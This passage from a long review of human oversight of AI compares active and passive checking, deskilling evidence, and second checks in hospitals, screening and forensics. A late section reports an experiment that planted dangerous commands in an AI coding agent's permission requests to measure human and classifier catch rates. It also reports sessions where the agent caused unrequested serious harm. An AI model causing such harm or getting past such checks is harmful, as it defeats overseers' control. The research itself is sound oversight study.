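Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, bringing the total repaired to 28. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened before anyone examined a relevant risk. In six of these, the person relied on the automatic checks alone, and in 23 they did only generic checking. In five other failures, people looked into a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

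The main obstacle was therefore choosing what to check. Once people had evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it 30 times out of 35. Requiring only some checking before approval would have changed little, because people already did this in 92% of cases. A rule better suited to the failures that occurred would require people to test each requirement and write down the expected result beforehand.

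Even that rule depends on someone thinking of the right input. Participants resolved nine of 12 defects in the Billing task but only one of 12 in the Conflicts task, where the function had to merge overlapping classes held in the same room. The defective code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. It would pass a test with two overlapping classes or with two classes an hour apart. Average confidence was 4.5 on Billing and 4.1 on Conflicts, so participants had little sense of how much worse they were doing on Conflicts.

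### Why this is not yet evidence for required testing

Participants in this study chose whether to write tests, so the link between diagnostic tests and caught defects is only a correlation. Better programmers may both write better tests and notice more defects by reading the code. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

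People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, which people had no reason to do if they had noticed nothing wrong. Telling everyone to spend five more minutes might therefore achieve much less than the gap suggests.

Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they resolved. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in general skill, but the two tasks could differ in difficulty, and finding a bug could itself make people feel they had checked thoroughly.

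Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly overrode the agent when its code was correct. A checker who misreads the requirement and expects the wrong total could mistake a working function for a faulty one and change it.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking after this feedback, but they recognised the defects in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Everyone received the feedback, so its effect can't be separated from that of practice.

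A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the pattern needs testing in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

Counting visible activity would be a poor substitute for looking at the tests themselves. People were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on defects they resolved, compared with 43% for defects they missed. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about unusual cases, which a manager who monitored keystrokes could mistake for inattention.

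### Has any trial isolated full reconstruction?

No trial in this section shows that reconstructing an AI's whole line of reasoning makes people better at catching its errors. De Jong and colleagues removed only part of an explanation. Ghosh and colleagues asked people to comment on steps they could already see. Le and colleagues had people reach their own judgement from evidence the AI had prepared, but the AI gave them no argument to reconstruct.

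Experiments support some ways of having people do part of the reasoning themselves. A partial explanation reduced overreliance compared with no explanation. Pointed questions from a reliable AI helped people find flaws in statements. Weighing the evidence for every option improved judgement in one of two trials. It is clear how the right test exposes a fault, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to write tests.

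The closest example to full reconstruction comes from teaching. Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared ways of keeping novice programmers mentally engaged with AI-generated code. In one, learners reasoned through the program step by step before seeing the AI's version. Ghosh and colleagues describe this method as the most effective, but it was meant to help people learn from the code rather than find faults in it.

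A direct test would randomly assign programmers to three groups and give them all the same mix of sound and faulty functions. The first group would work out each step from the requirements before seeing the AI's code, the second would write a test for each requirement, and the third would read the code and its full explanation. All three would have to be given the same amount of time, because in Buçinca and colleagues' trial a 30-second wait did about as well as answering first. The study would have to report both the catch rate and the false override rate.

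## Studies of whether overseers keep their skills

The trials so far counted the errors people caught while using a procedure. Other experiments had people work with an AI, then tested them without it. People tended to learn little when the AI gave them a complete answer, and more when it gave them information and left them to work out the answer. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not clearly help them learn. Nearly all of these experiments tested people on the same day they used the AI, and most tested them on doing the task rather than on finding faults in an AI's work.

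### Why supervisors lose practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job takes away the practice its supervisors need. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine handles normal operation and a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use, and knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall that knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Supervisors also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and takes more skill than usual to control.

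The first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills from their old jobs. Their successors would never have had those jobs. Experienced supervisors may lose their skills, while newcomers face the separate risk of never acquiring them.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators were commonly made to keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can copy down readings without taking them in. Keeping a log requires operators to produce something, as active checking does, but it exercises none of the skills they need in an emergency.

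A plant operator may go months between takeovers, whereas someone who approves AI-written code reads code all day. That reading may preserve some skills while others, such as writing a function from scratch, fade. Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment, so it can't show which skills an overseer could lose and still oversee well.

### Working the answer out from the AI's reasons

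*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI while using it. Online participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. For each fact, participants answered one question alone, a second with whatever help the experiment provided, and a third alone again.

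In the first experiment, the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, people answered first, then saw the same material and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. This design is a mild form of reconstruction, because the person supplies the final step of the reasoning.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible:

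gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Going from 60% to 80% is a gain of 0.5, because the score rose by 20 of the 40 points still available. If someone's score fell, the drop was divided by their first score instead. For comparison, the same people answered some questions without AI and were told only whether their answers were right.

| AI help | People | Gain with the AI's help | Later gain, alone | Later gain on facts practised without AI |
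|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's answers at the time, but only the third led to learning. Gajos and Mamykina got the same results with a new sample.

The failure of answering first is surprising because learning research suggests that even a wrong guess helps if a correction follows. On some questions, people instead answered, learned whether they were right, and then read the same kind of explanation with no mention of an AI. Their later gain in the second experiment was 0.35, compared with 0.12 when they answered first and then saw the AI's advice. People knew the AI could be wrong, so they may have accepted or rejected its recommendation without thinking about the reason. Answer-first checking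 may therefore teach overseers little unless they later learn which answers were right.

The AI in these experiments was always right, so they could not measure how often people catch its errors. The experiments were also short, and the median paid participant in the first one finished in six minutes.

A much larger trial found that withholding the answer prevented harm to learning but did not improve on ordinary practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which involved nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey and ran for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that withheld the answer, or without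 AI, and then took an exam alone.

Students with the ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but exam grades 17% lower. Students with the tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer, got practice grades 127% higher than students without AI. On the exam, they only matched that group, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Teachers had also contributed to the tutor's instructions, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, so some of the tutor's advantage over the chatbot may come from better hints.

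Other trials have found that AI help improves learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people and found that hints written by ChatGPT led to more learning than no help. The Decoder's *From AI to A* describes an experiment with nearly 1,200 people in which GPT-4's help with mathematics also improved learning. The comparison group in that experiment saw only the correct answers, whereas Bastani and colleagues' students without AI solved the problems themselves with their notes and textbook. An AI's explanation can therefore help more than a bare answer without helping more than ordinary practice.

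### Learning more but following as much bad advice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured both learning and overreliance. Their 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people, such as a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They judged five cases alone, then 14 with the form of help assigned to their group, then five more alone. The AI was right in about 71% of the 14 cases.

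The AI suggested Pilates for Natalie. In an ordinary explanation, it listed its reasons. In a contrastive explanation, it said that many people would choose resistance training and explained why Pilates was better for her flexibility. Another group chose first, and the AI compared its suggestion with their choice.

| Help in the middle 14 cases | Right afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
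|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a common choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice first, then contrast with it | 43% | 59% |

People who passively reviewed an explanation that included the contrast with a common choice learned the most. They learned more than people who saw an ordinary explanation, but followed just as much wrong advice. Answering first did not clearly improve either measure compared with the ordinary explanation.

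The two measures come from different parts of the experiment. Overreliance was measured in the middle cases, while people were still learning, and the experiment did not test whether those who had learned more would later catch more of the AI's errors. Whenever the AI was wrong, the common choice shown beside its suggestion was also wrong, so the contrast directed people to another wrong option.

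Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20% with AI help, but did not apply this rule to the group without AI. This makes the AI groups look somewhat better by comparison, though it should matter less when comparing one explanation with another.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, which is closer to an overseer's job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that would write the whole solution if asked, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

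The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the available points. The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains the difference. They had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

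They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them into six styles of use.

| Style | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
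| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last style is the most relevant to oversight, because these people let the AI do the work and then questioned it until they understood the work. But only two people did this. People also chose their own style, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may already have been struggling. The table suggests ideas to test in a trial, but it can't show that telling people to ask questions would raise their scores.

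People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. Retyping, like keeping Bainbridge's log, didn't require people to think about what they were writing.

The trial measured learning within about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would have in a real job. The assistant was a chatbot, so people at least had to decide what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks to leave people with even less practice, but they did not test any.

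### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

All these experiments involve people learning something new. Evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. This rate is the share of examinations in which the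 doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose by about three-quarters. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking and no centres without AI for comparison. Detection rates also fell most at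 the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The bottom row of the table is another reason for caution. AI raised the detection rate by about eight points across 20 randomised trials, but here the doctors' rate was lower with AI than it had been without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload would lower both later rates, but so could a loss of skill, if doctors had become careless even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered the unaided rates in the randomised trials, which would make the benefit of AI look larger than it is.

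Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, far more hands-on work than Bainbridge proposed. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors probably paid less attention on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect reduced motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI helped them look for growths. Lost attention might return faster than lost skill, but more practice might not restore it.

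A longer study did not find a decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises three years of work by 53 endoscopists, covering 4,712 colonoscopies with and without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues did not randomly assign the AI either, so their study does not prove that using AI improves doctors' skills, but it does make the Polish result hard to generalise.

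### What workers say about their own thinking

Surveys cover more kinds of work but do not test skill. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from gathering information and producing work to verifying and integrating what the AI produced.

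These are reports of effort, and someone who thinks less about a routine email may have lost no ability. People may also be poor judges of what they are losing. Students who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' trial were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they had learned.

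Most junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or how to implement something, because the AI had already answered. They still asked about business rules and system design. Those conversations may matter more to an overseer than questions of syntax, so the interviews don't show whether these developers will be worse at judging AI-written code.

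### From doing the task to catching its errors

Gajos and Mamykina, and Bastani and colleagues, measured only how well people did the task. Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people followed the AI's errors, but not after the training had ended. Shen and Tamkin tested fault-finding afterwards with debugging questions. However, a question about an error draws attention to it, while an overseer first has to suspect that something is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found adenomas without AI, which resembles catching an AI's omissions, but not how often doctors caught adenomas the AI had missed. None of these studies reports how often people whose skills had grown or faded overrode the AI when it was right.

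Ability to do the task does matter for oversight. Experience helped Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and Dissanayake and colleagues' advanced programmers fixed more hidden defects than the beginners did. A rough model shows why it is not enough. To correct an AI's error by working out the right answer, a person has to examine the output properly, reach that answer, and keep it despite the AI's disagreement. Write e for the chance of examining the output, h for the chance of then reaching the right answer, and k for the chance of keeping it. Then

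share of errors corrected = e × h × k

If e is 0.5, h is 0.6 and k is 0.7, to use invented numbers, the person corrects 21% of the AI's errors. Training that raises h to 0.8 increases this to 28%, while a procedure that makes the person examine everything increases it to 42% without improving their skill. The exercise experiment shows how large the gap between skill and correction can be. When the AI was wrong, people without AI chose correctly 29% of the time, and people with it only 14%.

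Falling scores on an unaided test are a reasonable warning sign of worse oversight, because someone who can no longer do a task will struggle to correct an AI's work on it. Rising scores are much weaker evidence that oversight has improved. The test also misses people who can reject a bad answer but can't produce a good one, even though rejecting it is often enough to prevent harm.

### No long comparison yet

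None of these studies followed overseers for months under both active checking and passive review. Bastani and colleagues' trial involved only four sessions, and neither colonoscopy study varied how doctors checked the AI's work. A case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, covers a longer period. Accountants at one firm relied for years on a system for managing fixed assets, and their loss of skill became apparent only after the firm stopped using it. The study had no comparison group of accountants who kept doing part of the work by hand.

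*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why these effects are difficult to measure. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but not at the scale on which they now use AI. Usage records cover that scale, but they show only what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under one arrangement and then the other, and name cognitive forcing as a possible remedy to study. Crossover trials are poorly suited to this question because skills gained or lost in the first period would carry over into the second. Separate groups would avoid that problem but require more people. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% would require each group to judge nearly 400 wrong outputs in the final test, and more if some people are consistently better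 than others.

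## Observations of second checks in hospitals, forensic laboratories and software teams

For decades, hospitals and forensic laboratories have had a second person check important work. Their experience shows how people apply a checking rule on an ordinary busy day, which short experiments cannot. The second person usually checks a colleague's work rather than an AI's but, like someone overseeing an AI, can either work out the answer themselves or endorse the one they are given.

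A second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) pass both. If the second checker copies the first, 20% still pass, and the employer has paid for two checks and received one. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Write m for the share of errors each checker misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses. Then

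share of errors that pass both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 lets 12% through.

Checkers who work separately can still have correlated misses, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If nobody can see a fifth of the errors and everybody catches the rest, each checker misses 20% and so does the pair.

False alarms add up too. If two independent checkers each wrongly object to 5% of correct answers, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, they will reject nearly 10% of correct answers. So the results also depend on how disagreements are resolved.

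### Medication double-checks

An independent double-check of a medicine is a form of answer-first checking. One nurse prepares the dose. A second nurse, who isn't told what to expect, reads the order, works out the right dose for the patient's weight and compares it with what is in the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is five milligrams of morphine" and the second confirms it, which is much closer to passive review.

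Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) sent trained observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and included a flow chart explaining how to do one.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
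| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A manager who counted signatures would have concluded that nurses followed the policy more than 90% of the time.

A reviewer who did not know how nurses had checked each dose identified errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a double-check and 71 per 100 when they did not. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This result is compatible with a moderate benefit from primed checks. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about their effect.

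For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, so some may have asked because they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, and careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer mistakes.

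*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, covered 13 studies, only three of them of good quality, and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. In one of the better studies, nurses at a British children's hospital followed 11 of 15 checking steps for at least 90% of doses. The step they skipped most often was double-checking the dose calculation, which required the second nurse to produce a number. They did this for only 30% of doses.

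The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep independent double-checks but use them judiciously. This is compatible with the review, because weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is no benefit.

A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested independent checks. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. The last column below, calculated with the formula above, shows how many errors pairs would have caught if their misses had been uncorrelated.

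| | One nurse | Two nurses, observed | Two nurses, if misses were uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |

Overall, adding a second nurse gave about half the improvement that would have been expected if the two nurses' misses were uncorrelated. Experienced nurses came close to the full improvement. Early-career nurses showed none, and their apparent decline could be due to chance. Part of the shortfall seems to come from social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when somebody else shares the job. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. An overseer who knows that another person or program will look at the same output might also make less effort.

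Checkers can miss an error even when they look at the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow double-checking procedures, ten of which examined what affects adherence. Nurses skipped or weakened the check for reasons that included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, a low perceived risk and the lack of a free second nurse. Most of these are workplace conditions that more training would not change. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a documented check may not have been independent. Similarly,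 an answer that an AI overseer must type themselves may not be independent if they can open the AI's answer in another window first.

### Second readers in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some hide the first reader's decision from the second, which is called blinding. Screening software can enforce blinding, so it is easier to maintain in routine use than silence between two nurses. Programmes also learn about many missed cancers later, when the women are diagnosed, so they can use ordinary work to estimate the share of cancers that readers catch.

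*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme that alternated between blinded and non-blinded reading every month, over 87,487 mammograms. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared records for 1.1 million women at 43 centres in England, some of which used blinding.

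| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded | England, blinded | England, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 83% | 76% | 82% | 83% |
| Share of women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |

Blinding helped the Dutch readers catch more cancers but also led to more false alarms. In England, it made no clear difference to the share of cancers caught and was associated with slightly fewer false alarms. The results probably differed because the programmes handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, so a more independent second reader could only add recalls. English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a panel, who could overrule a false alarm.

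Among women attending their first screening in England, second readers recalled an estimated 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled when they could see that decision, and 69.8% when they could not. Seeing the decision made no difference when the first reader had not recalled the woman. Some second readers therefore seem to have copied decisions to recall, and those cases did not get the third opinion that might have corrected them.

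Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the English comparison. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, although first readers had no earlier decision to see. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or different patients. The Dutch comparison is more convincing because the same programme switched back and forth.

In Scotland, second readers of mammograms start without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The records don't show who looked, and agreement was not reliably related to how many cancers each pair found. Still, if people defer to a senior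 colleague when looking is optional, they may well do the same with an AI that has a reputation for accuracy.

Even a blinded second reader adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's additional recalls led to another 82. Those additional recalls also included 530 women without cancer, about 6.5 for each extra cancer. Most people would accept that many false alarms to find a cancer, but few would accept them to find a typing error.

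AI can take over part of the second reader's job. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from one to ten. One radiologist read examinations scored nine or below, and two read those scored ten. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

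AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The AI-supported readers could see the AI's assessment as they worked. This is a strong result for AI support and a reason not to assume that showing people an AI's opinion must make their judgments worse.

However, the trial did not test whether radiologists should judge before seeing the AI's assessment. Everyone in the AI group worked under the same arrangement, which combined risk scores, marks and a different allocation of readers. Recording an unaided judgement first might have raised the catch rate further, lowered it, or left it unchanged while taking longer.

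In another Swedish study, the AI replaced one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. That study did not compare the two orders either, but it shows that a programme can gain from AI without showing the AI's opinion to the radiologist reading alongside it.

### Blind verification of fingerprints

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to someone else. The two additional FBI examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

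Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case years before, but told them it was the mistaken match from the Mayfield case. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the story was unusually suggestive. Glenn Langenburg and colleagues found that examiners who received biasing information gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who did not. Knowing a colleague's opinion can therefore make people more cautious as well as more compliant.

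In blind verification, a second examiner compares the fingerprints without knowing what the first concluded. The best estimate of its value comes from a test by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. Examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second examiner would have caught all of them, along with most of the wrong exclusions. However, the examiners knew they were in a study and may have been more careful than in casework.

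Sequential unmasking controls when an examiner receives each piece of information. The examiner first marks the details in the crime scene print, and only then sees the suspect's print. They can still change their marks, but the changes stay on record.

In another experiment by Ulery and colleagues, examiners added or removed details in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. Most of those revisions accompanied correct answers, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. But in the experiment's only false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching details after seeing the second print. A supervisor could use a record of such changes to choose which matches to recheck. An AI review tool could likewise have a person list what a correct answer must contain before they read the AI's answer, then record what they cross off afterwards.

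### Measuring what people miss

Watching people work can show whether they follow a procedure and how they change it under pressure. Westbrook and colleagues discovered by observation that a mandatory independent check hardly ever took place. Observation is much worse at showing what a check achieves, because people tend to check more carefully when the work is risky or they feel unsure, so checked and unchecked work differ from the start. Alternating procedures by month, as the Dutch programme did, reduces this problem, and assigning them at random reduces it further.

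Observers also can't count errors that nobody discovers. Airports address this with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should press a button to report it, and the software then shows whether there was a test image. Because the airport knows which bags had one, it can calculate a catch rate during ordinary shifts. It can also estimate the false override rate, since real weapons are so rare that nearly all the other bags screeners report are harmless.

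Measuring one screener's catch rate precisely takes many test images. A screener who reports 160 of 200 test images has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 85%. Test images also make threats more common than they really are, and people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare.

A high score covers only the kinds of threat in the image library. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, not just the person watching the X-ray. An organisation that plants errors in AI output will face the same limit, because it can plant only the errors it has thought of. It also has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the work.

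### Approving an AI agent's commands

The programming agent Claude Code traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone does not show that people miss errors. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. A 97% approval rate would prove that users had approved something bad only if more than 3% of the requests deserved rejection. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do not approve everything by reflex. However, people can reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something else.

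Anthropic measured the catch rate with the airports' method. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, and testers rejected fewer of these commands later in long sessions. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

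The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers' misses had been uncorrelated with the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, although neither had access to the other's decisions. Having these testers approve every command as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

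The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a company's database might do better. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result. The company did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands. The experiment compared passive review with an automated check, but no group had to check actively, for instance by writing down what a command would delete before approving it. The experiment therefore shows that a permission prompt can be a very poor safeguard, but not that active checking would be a better one.

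Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Like the nurses, many users bypassed the procedure. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Requiring more effort for each approval could lead more people to switch the requests off, unless their employer prevents it.

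### What people say about checking AI

Most AI users have no permission prompt or second reader and decide for themselves whether to check the output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The paper came out in September 2026, but they ran the survey in May 2025, so the answers describe habits formed with much weaker models.

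Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter described comparing it with other sources, such as a search engine or a website. Because people answered in their own words, others may have done the same without mentioning it. Common reasons people gave for not checking were that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew.

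Such answers can't be converted into a catch rate, because "checking" could mean working out an answer independently, opening one of the AI's links or rereading its text. Most of the nurses in Sydney could likewise have truthfully said that they double-checked medicines.

In the survey, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the only errors are hard to spot. ChatGPT's sorting function from the first section had tidy code and passed its tests, so these respondents would have had no reason to check it.

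## What active checking costs in time, fatigue and output

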